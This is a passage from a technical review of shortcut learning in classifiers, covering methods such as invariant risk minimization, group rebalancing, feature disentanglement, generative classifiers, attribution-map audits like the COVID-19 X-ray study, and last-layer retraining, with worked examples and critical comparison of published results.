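Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses the fact that a cue is often more reliable in some places than in others. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine two collections of photographs, which they call environments, each from a different country. Cows stand on green pastures in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% from the other. The link between cows and grass varies between the environments, but cows look the same in both. Engineers usually shuffle the pictures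 together, which discards this information.

IRM looks for features for which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. Its practical version adds up, over the environments e,

R(e) + λ × [slope of R(e) when all scores are multiplied by s, at s = 1]²,

where R(e) is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if making the model slightly more or less confident would not lower the loss in that environment.

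If a cue is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, the best score for a model that uses only this cue is the log odds, which is 1.39 in the first and 2.20 in the second. No single score is best in both, so the model incurs a penalty. A feature that is right 75% of the time in both environments has a best score of 1.10 in each, so a model that uses only this feature can avoid the penalty.

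Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, in which the task is to tell low digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test, while invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test. Minimizing the average training loss more thoroughly would not have helped ERM, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

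In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show that, in a linear model with unlimited data, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions in the varying features. Otherwise its solution relies on those features. Two environments might therefore be enough for a cue as simple as colour, but a photographic background varies in far more ways. For nonlinear models, they construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the objective and almost matches the ideal one on the training distribution, but behaves like an ERM model on nearly every input in a sufficiently different environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of IRM can fail even on very simple problems and generalize worse than ERM.

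The engineer does not have to name the cue but must know which environment each example came from. Dividing a dataset at random does not help, because the cue is then equally reliable in every part. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a variant called ZIN that infers the division, but needs additional information about each example to do so.

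### Restricting what the network can use

Arjovsky and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy on the coloured digits. They removed the colour from every image and trained with ERM. Test accuracy was 73.0%, six points higher than with IRM and close to the 75% possible from shape alone.

An architecture can also prevent a classifier from using a cue. A convolutional design, for example, would have prevented Geirhos and colleagues' network from sorting stars and moons by position. Such restrictions add almost no computation to training, but the engineer must know the cue and be able to separate it from the core feature. Colour is easy to remove, but removing the background requires the outline of every bird, including birds in images classified after training. The task depends on some cues, so they cannot be removed. A model that never received the word "not" could not tell a contradiction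 from an entailment, so Clark and colleagues discourage reliance on such features instead of hiding them.

In a concept bottleneck model, the network first estimates properties that people have named, such as webbed feet or a hooked beak, and a small final classifier receives only these estimates. Water in the background is not one of these properties, so the final classifier has no direct access to it. People can also inspect and correct the estimates. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, include such corrections among the ways to suppress a shortcut without retraining.

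The bottleneck needs a label for every property in every training image, and a list of properties that covers what the task requires. Even then, the shortcut can reappear when the network predicts the properties. Suppose that all the waterbirds and none of the landbirds in the invented set of 1,000 photographs have webbed feet. Water then predicts "webbed feet" in 98% of the photographs, as well as it predicts "waterbird", so a network can learn to predict webbed feet whenever it detects water. The bottleneck makes this easier to notice, for instance when the network predicts webbed feet in a picture where the feet are hidden.

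### Separating the task from the cue

Feature disentanglement gives the cue its own part of the network. The network turns an image into a list of numbers and splits the list in two. One part, z₁, predicts the label, and the other, z₂, predicts the cue. Training minimizes

(task loss + cue loss) / 2 + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. Only z₁ is used for the final decision. The method requires the value of the cue for every training image.

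Müller and Berens compared three choices of D on three tasks. They also tested adversarial training and rebalancing, which repeats examples from the rare groups. The tasks were telling low digits from high ones, with line thickness as the cue; detecting pleural effusion on X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue; and detecting drusen (deposits under the retina), with an artificial image filter as the cue. The cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. The table gives the AUC, multiplied by 100, on test images with this association reversed.

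| Training | Digits | Effusion | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversarial training | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91 | 49 | 82 |

Müller and Berens conclude that disentanglement and rebalancing work best together. The X-ray results offer little support for this, because the combination with distance correlation scored 85 and rebalancing alone scored 84, while results varied by four or five points between training runs. The evidence from the retinal scans is stronger. The combination was eight points ahead there and much more consistent, but the cue was artificial. The advantage also depends on how strong the association is. On the digits, none of the methods improved substantially on ERM until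 the cue was more than about 85% reliable.

The results depend heavily on the choice of D. Distance correlation and mutual information are zero only if the two parts are independent. Maximum mean discrepancy, as the benchmark uses it, is zero whenever both parts have the same distribution, even if they are identical copies and each completely determines the other. This may explain its poor results. When it was combined with rebalancing on the digits, a simple classifier could read the line thickness from z₁ with 98% accuracy. Mutual information worked well without rebalancing, but estimating it requires a second network, with several extra updates for each update of the main one.

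However, a network can rely less on a cue without separating it better. After rebalancing alone, the line thickness could be read from z₁ with 84% accuracy, slightly more than the 80% after ERM. But the AUC on the reversed digits rose from 88 to 97, so the network relied on the cue much less even though it still encoded it.

### Modeling the input given the label

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the input. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, reverse this. Their generative classifiers learn how probable an input is given each label, and then apply Bayes' rule:

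p(label | input) ∝ p(input | label) × p(label).

The image classifier is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures, that also takes a label as input. To classify a picture, it adds random noise and predicts that noise, once with the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird". It repeats this with 100 noise samples and chooses the label with the smaller average error. The text classifier puts a label marker before the passage and chooses the label for which a language model assigns the passage the highest probability.

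A generative classifier should rely less on shortcuts because its loss covers the whole input. Once an ordinary classifier has recognized the water behind a waterbird, its loss on that picture is small, and learning to recognize the bird would reduce it only a little more. A generative classifier must still model the feathers and the beak. Li and colleagues checked this on CivilComments by measuring the gradient, which determines how much each example changes the model. The gradient from majority examples soon vanished for the ordinary classifier but grew slightly during training for the generative one.

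A classifier can learn the core feature and still follow the cue when the two conflict. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and body and background are independent for each kind of bird. A background that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1, and a body that is right 99.9% of the time gives odds of 999 to 1. For a waterbird over land, the combined odds are 999 to 19 in favour of "waterbird". If the body is right only 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, even a perfect generative classifier follows the background.

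Li and colleagues found a similar limit in artificial data. When the core feature varied little within each class, a linear generative classifier put almost no weight on the cue after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and minority examples.

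In the tests on real benchmarks, every classifier was trained from scratch and all settings were chosen without group labels. The generative classifier reached 79.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for ERM and 32.9% for training twice. On CelebA it reached 69.4%, barely ahead of the 68.9% from sampling the two classes equally. On CivilComments it raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 61.4%, but overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

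The diffusion model was trained from scratch, but it works on images compressed by a pretrained model. With a simple compressor fitted only to Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 61.7%. That is still almost twice ERM's, but a good part of the advantage on this benchmark depended on the pretrained compressor. Model size is a less likely explanation, since larger versions of the ordinary classifier did no better.

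The image model has 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50, and takes about three days to train on one graphics processor. Classifying a picture into one of two classes takes 200 passes through the network instead of one. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation needed to use such classifiers "impractically high".

### Are tuning and balancing enough?

Some of these gains may come from comparing a new method with a poorly tuned old one. On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% with Sagawa and colleagues' standard settings, and 72.6% when Liu and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy. The difference is almost 13 points, nearly as large as the further gain from training twice, and tuning may account for much of it.

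Simple balancing or reweighting can also match or beat more complex methods. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work that improved worst-group accuracy by shrinking the large classes, or sampling all classes equally, and otherwise training as usual. Liu and colleagues concede that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments. On HANS, which tests models on sentence pairs that share their words, Clark and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9% with the product of experts, but to 69.2% by giving more weight to the examples their biased model got wrong.

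The best opposing evidence comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who tuned ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO over the same range of penalties and stopping times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | Fixed group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the image datasets, fixed weights produced most of the improvement. On MultiNLI they made results worse, apparently because they overemphasized one rare group at the expense of the others, while group DRO gained 11 points. Weighting also did poorly when Clark and colleagues added a token that usually ruled out one of three labels without indicating which of the other two was right. The biased model then gave almost every correct label a probability of about one half, so all examples received nearly the same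 weight. Weighting reached 70.4%, the product of experts 77.3%, and training on data without the bias 78.9%.

The objection also depends on whether "balancing" means balancing the groups or the classes. Balancing the groups requires the same labels as group DRO, so its success suggests that knowing the groups matters more than the exact objective. Balancing the classes requires no knowledge of the cue, but its effect varies widely across datasets. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 68.9% on CelebA but lowered it slightly on Waterbirds, from 32.2% to 31.6%. An engineer who has group labels should probably start with balanced groups and early stopping, then move to group DRO if accuracy on one group still lags.

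### Why every method needs outside information

Suppose a training set contains only waterbirds over water, labelled 1, and landbirds over land, labelled 0. The labels fit two tasks equally well, classifying the bird and classifying the habitat, much as in Scimeca and colleagues' images, where colour and shape always agreed. A learning procedure therefore produces the same classifier whichever task is intended. For a waterbird over land, the correct answer is 1 in the bird task and 0 in the habitat task, so either answer is right for one task and wrong for the other. On images where bird and habitat conflict, the classifier's accuracies in the two tasks therefore add up to 100%, and no objective or architecture can bring both above 50%.

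A few exceptions in the data make it possible to tell the features apart, but not to decide which one people want. One option is to choose the feature that predicts the label most consistently, as generative classifiers tend to do. This works on Waterbirds, where the label always matches the bird, but on the coloured digits it would select colour, because colour predicts the label more consistently than shape does.

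Other methods make different assumptions. Training twice assumes that a network learns the cue before the core feature. If it learned the core feature first, its mistakes would mostly be blurred or mislabeled birds, and repeating those images in the second round would not help. IRM assumes that the cue varies between environments and the core feature does not. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that in their own model, without some such assumption, the label's causal relationships to the two kinds of feature are "a priori indistinguishable".

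Instead of relying on the assumption, group DRO and disentanglement use labels for the cue, a concept bottleneck uses a list of relevant properties, and training on grayscale images uses a person's judgment that colour is irrelevant. The amount of information can be small. Training twice, for example, used group labels for 119 validation images. But Liu and colleagues point out that someone must already know about the cue to provide even a small set of group labels.

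## Using explanations to find a shortcut nobody suspected

Most of the tests and remedies so far require someone to name the cue. Explanation methods instead start from the trained model and show which parts of an input, or which changes to it, affect the output. Nobody had suspected the source tag on the horse pictures until researchers looked at attribution maps, which are one such method. A person or another program still has to recognize a cue in the result.

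### Tracing an output back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse maps, divides a model's score for a class among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. Each neuron passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R(i) = Σ over j of [ z(i, j) / Σ over i of z(i, j) ] × R(j)

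Here z(i, j) is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically the activation of i times the weight of the connection. Under the conservation rule, every neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

Suppose a network's score for "waterbird" depends on the bird's body, with a value of 1, and on the water, with a value of 2, through two hidden neurons:

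first neuron = 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 4

second neuron = 1 × 1 + 2.5 × 2 = 6

score = 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 8

In the backward pass, the first neuron receives a relevance of 2 and the second receives 6. The body supplied three quarters of the first neuron's value and a sixth of the second's, so it gets 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The water gets 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, and the two totals add up to 8.

A gradient map, by contrast, would give body and water almost equal values, because one more unit of body would raise the score by 2.5 and one more unit of water by 2.75. Lapuschkin and colleagues prefer LRP because it explains the output, while the gradient describes how the output would vary. They compared the two methods on a network that plays the video game Breakout by digging a tunnel through a wall of bricks. LRP marked the ball and the tunnel, while the gradient marked the area around the ball but not the tunnel.

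LRP has several versions, and they can produce different maps for the same network. If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large. To prevent this, some versions add a small constant to the denominator, and others treat positive and negative contributions separately. Conservation doesn't guarantee that removing a feature would lower the score by that feature's relevance. It would in the small example, but this can fail in a deep network because the neurons respond nonlinearly.

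### Sorting thousands of maps

One map explains one prediction, and few people have the patience to study thousands. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, add that success depends on the examiner's perception and knowledge of the field. Spectral relevance analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, sorts the maps first:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of a class.
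2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells, adding up the relevance within each cell.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking two maps if either is among the k most similar to the other. The researchers set k to the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Divide the graph into clusters with few links between them (spectral clustering).
5. Have a person inspect the clusters and work out what the model was responding to in each.

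The fourth step uses the eigenvalues of the matrix L = D − W, where W contains a 1 for each linked pair and D contains each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces of the graph. For example, four maps linked in two pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding one link between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Real clusters usually have some links between them, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

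The Fisher vector model's maps for the horse pictures formed four clusters. One was for horses with riders, one was for hurdles, and two were for the source tag, which is positioned differently in upright and wide pictures. Clustering the photographs themselves only grouped similar scenes and colours.

The analysis also revealed a fault in the deep network, which had looked like the more reliable of the two models. Its maps for aeroplanes formed several clusters, and in one small cluster the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this pattern.

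Preprocessing created the cue at those edges. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had scaled each picture to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the remaining space by repeating the border pixels. A wide picture of an aeroplane in flight therefore gained plain blue bands above and below, which someone checking the stored photographs would not have seen. The association between aeroplanes and sky came from the photographs, but the preprocessing made it a uniform band in a fixed place.

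To test the finding, the researchers compared six ways of making the pictures square. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative to repeating the border lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, and sky-blue bands lowered it less than cropping or bands of a random colour did. On pictures without aeroplanes, adding bands of a suitable plain colour raised the score, especially when the bands were above and below the picture. The network therefore used the padding but did not mainly depend on it, since most of the relevance in aeroplane pictures fell on the aeroplane.

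The method compares where relevance falls in each image, so it should work best for cues that appear in the same position across images. Someone must still inspect the results by hand, which becomes a burden with hundreds of classes. Anders and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet for this reason.

### Concept vectors and counterfactual explanations

A concept vector describes a property instead of a place. To make one for water, an auditor collects pictures with and without water, records the network's activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights form the vector v, which points from "no water" towards "water". So far this is only a probe, which shows that the network encodes water. The sensitivity score brings in the decision:

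S = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations) · v

In the LRP example, the gradient at the hidden layer is (0.5, 1). If the concept vector for water is (0.2, 0.98), the sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.98 = 1.08, so a step of 0.1 in the direction of water would raise the "waterbird" score by about 0.11. TCAV, the best-known test of this kind, computes the share of a class's pictures with positive sensitivity.

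The result depends on the example pictures. If the pictures with water are also bluer, the vector may represent blue rather than water. A more basic limitation is that the auditor has to choose the concept. Anders and colleagues point out that such methods can measure only effects that someone already expects, so these methods are better suited to checking a suspicion that came from a cluster of maps.

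To produce a counterfactual explanation, an algorithm alters an input until the classifier's decision flips, and the auditor compares the two versions. The algorithm selects what to change, whereas in the counterfactual edits used to test reliance, the tester picks the cue beforehand. If the algorithm gets a landbird classified as a waterbird by painting a lake behind it, the auditor learns that the background affects the decision, even without having suspected it. The altered picture has to stay realistic because changes too small for a person to notice can also flip a network's decision, so researchers often use image generators to make the changes.

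### An audit of COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network in the same way and audited it. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative ones came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly, with no minority examples as exceptions.

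The network did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance (probably half of its margin above an AUC of 0.5) on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on the Spanish data and poorly on the first network's data, even though its positive and negative training images came from one region and one research team.

DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Performance also dropped for simpler models, and for the original network when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. Shortcuts remained the best explanation, but the researchers could not tell from the drop alone what those shortcuts were.

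Attribution maps suggested possible shortcuts. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. The maps also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use these regions to look for COVID-19, and the researchers suspected they reflected how the patients had been positioned.

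To make the counterfactual images, the researchers trained one generator to make negative X-rays look positive and another to do the reverse. Two other networks tested whether the results resembled real X-rays of the target class, and a penalty ensured that converting an image to the other class and back restored the original. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders.

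These changes are evidence of dataset bias, but they do not show that the classifier relied on the altered features, because the generators learned from the X-rays without using the classifier. In a separate check, the classifier reliably assigned the altered X-rays to their new class, so it must have used at least some of what the generators had changed. Because the generators changed the lungs and the markers together, the check could not show whether the classifier used the lungs, the markers or both.

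DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited single features by hand. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies its odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported p-values, none of these swaps lowered the positive image's log odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual X-rays, so they show that such cues can change a diagnosis, but not how much they matter on average.

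The audit also showed that a good result at another hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so relying on such cues could raise accuracy everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure the share, and being able to predict sex from an X-ray doesn't show that the COVID-19 network used it. The evidence on positioning is stronger because they edited the positioning in the images.

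*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* mentions a review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

Other cues in such data, such as sharpness, belong to the whole image and have no location, so an attribution map would have trouble showing them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each look for one kind of cue. If such a classifier can separate the positive X-rays in a collection from the negative ones, the collection contains that cue. Image sharpness and contrast each predicted the label in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

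### How often explanations miss a shortcut

Published audits are mostly successes, so it is hard to tell from them how often audits fail. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues measured this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using models whose shortcuts they had created themselves. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

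The researchers counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to pictures the model had placed in other classes switched its prediction to the marked class for more than 85% of them. For the comparison models, which ignored the signals, fewer than 10% switched. The researchers then compared attribution maps using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for the tag, with the range over four attribution methods.

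| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged pictures: model that relies on the tag, against an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Tagged pictures: model that ignores the tag, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Untagged pictures: the two models' maps against each other | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

An auditor looking at tagged pictures would usually see the tag highlighted when the model relied on it, but the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. On the dog pictures, there was hardly any difference between the two cases. With the plain gradient, the map for the model that ignored the tag was slightly closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the map for the model that relied on it (0.71).

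The third row represents an auditor who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this auditor. The numbers alone don't show that, since many fall between 0.2 and 0.4, which their own rule of thumb counts as only weak similarity. So the maps did differ, but a real auditor has no second model to compare with, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. This is a harder test than the horse audit, where some of the pictures contained the tag.

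All four attribution methods did poorly on every measure for the blurred background. Concept vectors revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and they caused fewer false alarms, but they missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it. The vectors gave no sign of a problem when the researchers tested only unrelated concepts.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

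| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept vectors rejected the defective model. Adebayo and colleagues call the other methods ineffective, which is a little too strong. Even without a warning, people with attribution maps or concept vectors were less confident in the defective model, rating it one point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations rated both the same.

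### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the measurements were at fault. They compared an ideal attribution map with pure random noise in a toy task. On the measure for known shortcuts, the ideal map scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965, so a high similarity score may be very weak evidence that a map is good.

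They proposed a different test. For each artificial signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a classifier that predicts, from a single explanation, whether the model being explained relies on the signal. They then tested the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

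Given attribution maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99% to 100% of the time on another. On the second set, it was almost as accurate when the maps came from pictures that lacked the signal and belonged to unaffected classes, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

So the maps can contain traces of a shortcut that isn't visible in the picture. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same shortcut it was trained to detect. An auditor who has one model and doesn't suspect a particular shortcut has no such training set, and photographs are far more varied than simple shapes. The result weakens the claim that explanations lack the information, but it doesn't show how the auditor could find the shortcut.

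*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses language models to search for shortcuts. The method silences or replaces short stretches of a recording to find which ones affect a sound classifier most. Six audio-language models describe those stretches, and another language model looks for descriptions that recur within a class. The method keeps a concept only if at least three of the six models found it.

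The researchers tested this on five classifiers, each trained on recordings in which a target sound always came with another sound. Four had learned a shortcut. The classifier for liquids, for example, had a recall of 0.85 on recordings of liquids with a woman speaking and 0.58 on those without. The method identified the shortcut in three of the four cases: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For birds, whose recordings contained wind, it reported only a "continuous sound". The fifth classifier, for dogs, had not learned to use the ticking clock in its training recordings, and the method did not report a clock.

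This is better evidence against Adebayo and colleagues' pessimism, because nobody specified in advance which sounds to look for. The test was small, though, and all the cues were sounds that can occur at a particular moment. The method also returned "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise" for an applause classifier trained without laughter. The explosion was probably misheard applause. Bolaños and colleagues trace the beep to music that the procedure had cut off, and regard such concepts as possible further shortcuts. Whether they are shortcuts remains a guess until someone removes the music or the crowd noise and measures the effect.

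Methods that look inside the network have not solved this problem either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, show promise when the spurious feature is simple but often find nothing on data unlike the training set.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A single summary of a dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some of its pictures. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore sort pictures by the kind of shortcut they seem to involve. They compute three attribution maps for each picture: one from the audited model, one from a reference model trained on balanced data, and one from a model that predicts the cue, such as a person's sex. They remove whatever the reference map explains from the first and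 third maps, and mark the regions where the remainders agree. A second comparison marks the regions that matter for the task. The method then finds recurring patterns in these regions, usually eight per dataset.

On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair, the model misclassified nine of the ten pictures most typical of one pattern. Of those ten, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. The pictures most typical of other patterns all showed women. Achara and colleagues also used the patterns to predict errors. They estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test pictures, then used those rates to rank the other half by risk of error. The riskiest 20% contained far more than 20% of the errors on all five datasets, which included X-rays, tissue samples and skin lesions.

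It is less certain that the regions marked as the shortcut actually contain it. Hiding the regions marked as relevant to the task lowered accuracy more than hiding random regions in nearly every case, as expected. But hiding the shortcut regions had mixed effects, and on Waterbirds it widened the gap between the best and worst groups. One possible reason is that the method also marks regions that both models weight less than expected. Achara and colleagues also warn that hiding part of a picture makes it unlike the training data.

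The method also needs labels for the suspected attribute and a balanced dataset for the reference model. It can show that a known attribute affects a model through several parts of the image, but it won't find an attribute that nobody has thought of.

### Confirming what an audit finds

A highlighted region is only a candidate shortcut. One open question is whether its association with the label is spurious, and answering it takes knowledge of the task as well as statistics. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which concerns judgments of text quality, describes an audit that records each test of a feature in a table, along with the assumption its result depends on.

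The other question is whether the model relies on the cue. To answer it, the auditor makes a counterfactual edit to the cue in many examples and averages the effect on the model's output. As a control, the auditor makes edits of the same size elsewhere in the picture, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches. For a cue without a location, such as sharpness, the edit has to change the whole image. If preprocessing introduced the cue, the auditor can vary the preprocessing, as in the aeroplane tests. When no edit can change the cue alone, the auditor can instead use the test that Brown and colleagues used for patients' age.

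Finding no shortcut in the explanations is weak evidence that the model has none, especially if the images the auditor examined don't contain the cue or if the cue is spread over the whole image. The auditor can then list what differed between the data sources, such as hospital, scanner, file format and preprocessing, and test the model's reliance on each.

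## Correcting a trained model, and how the remedies compare

An engineer who has confirmed a shortcut in a trained network may not want to train a new one, because training may have been expensive and the data may contain too few examples that break the association. The methods below instead change the existing network's last layer, activations or loss, or fine-tune it on new examples. Most need some examples labeled with the cue.

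### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier multiplies each activation it receives by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces deep feature reweighting, which keeps the rest of the network unchanged and fits a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. This takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even for large networks trained on ImageNet.

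Model D from the invented bird example shows why this can work. Its score was b + 2g, where b stands for the bird's body and g for the background. In a set with equal numbers from all four groups, the background doesn't predict the label, so the new last layer gives g a weight near zero and the score depends on b. But if the network's activations contained only g, no last layer could repair it. The method therefore assumes that the network learned the core feature during ordinary training (ERM) but gave it too little weight. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) states more strictly that ERM must learn the features well and independently of one another.

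The balanced examples should also be new to the network. If the network has memorized the minority examples in its training data, its activations already separate them, so retraining the last layer on the same images does little to help it classify new ones.

Later studies reported gains even when the held-out examples were as skewed as the training data, which is puzzling if the gains come from balanced data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that training moves the activations of each class towards a single point dominated by the majority group, and that this doesn't happen to held-out examples. They found no such collapse on four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training.

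They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, the ERM networks also trained on the held-out examples. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained at the same ratio.

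The earlier gains had come from balance that nobody had counted. On Waterbirds, researchers usually take the held-out images from the validation split, which has balanced backgrounds. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

e^(−γp),

where p is the probability that the original model gave to the correct label and γ is a constant (a second factor balances the classes). With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Poorly classified images tend to come from the minority groups, so the weights roughly balance the groups, much as training twice does.

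On MultiNLI, whose classes are balanced from the start, ERM had a higher worst-group accuracy than every version of last-layer retraining that Hill and colleagues tried without group labels. The practical advantage of retraining the last layer is therefore that an engineer has to balance or label only the held-out examples, and that fitting one layer is quick.

### Removing a direction from the activations

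Projection leaves the weights alone and removes the cue from the activations. Anders and colleagues developed it as part of a family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts an extra layer into the network that computes

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z).

Here a is the list of activations, v is the cue's concept vector, scaled to length 1, and z is the mean of the activations for clean examples, which lack the cue. The formula removes vᵀ(a − z), the distance from z to a along v.

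Suppose a = (3, 4), v = (0, 1) and z = (2, 1). Then a − z = (1, 3), its component along v is 3, and h(a) = (3, 4) − (0, 3) = (3, 1). The correction leaves the first number unchanged and sets the second to 1 for every input, so later layers can't use the second to tell inputs apart.

The projection should hardly change clean examples, since they already lie close to z in the direction of v. The corrected network may therefore need no further training if the cue is a watermark that appears in only one class. Cues such as a person's sex have no clean value, so the choice of z is arbitrary and the later layers may need fine-tuning. The layers before the projection must stay fixed during fine-tuning, because the network could otherwise learn to represent the cue in another direction.

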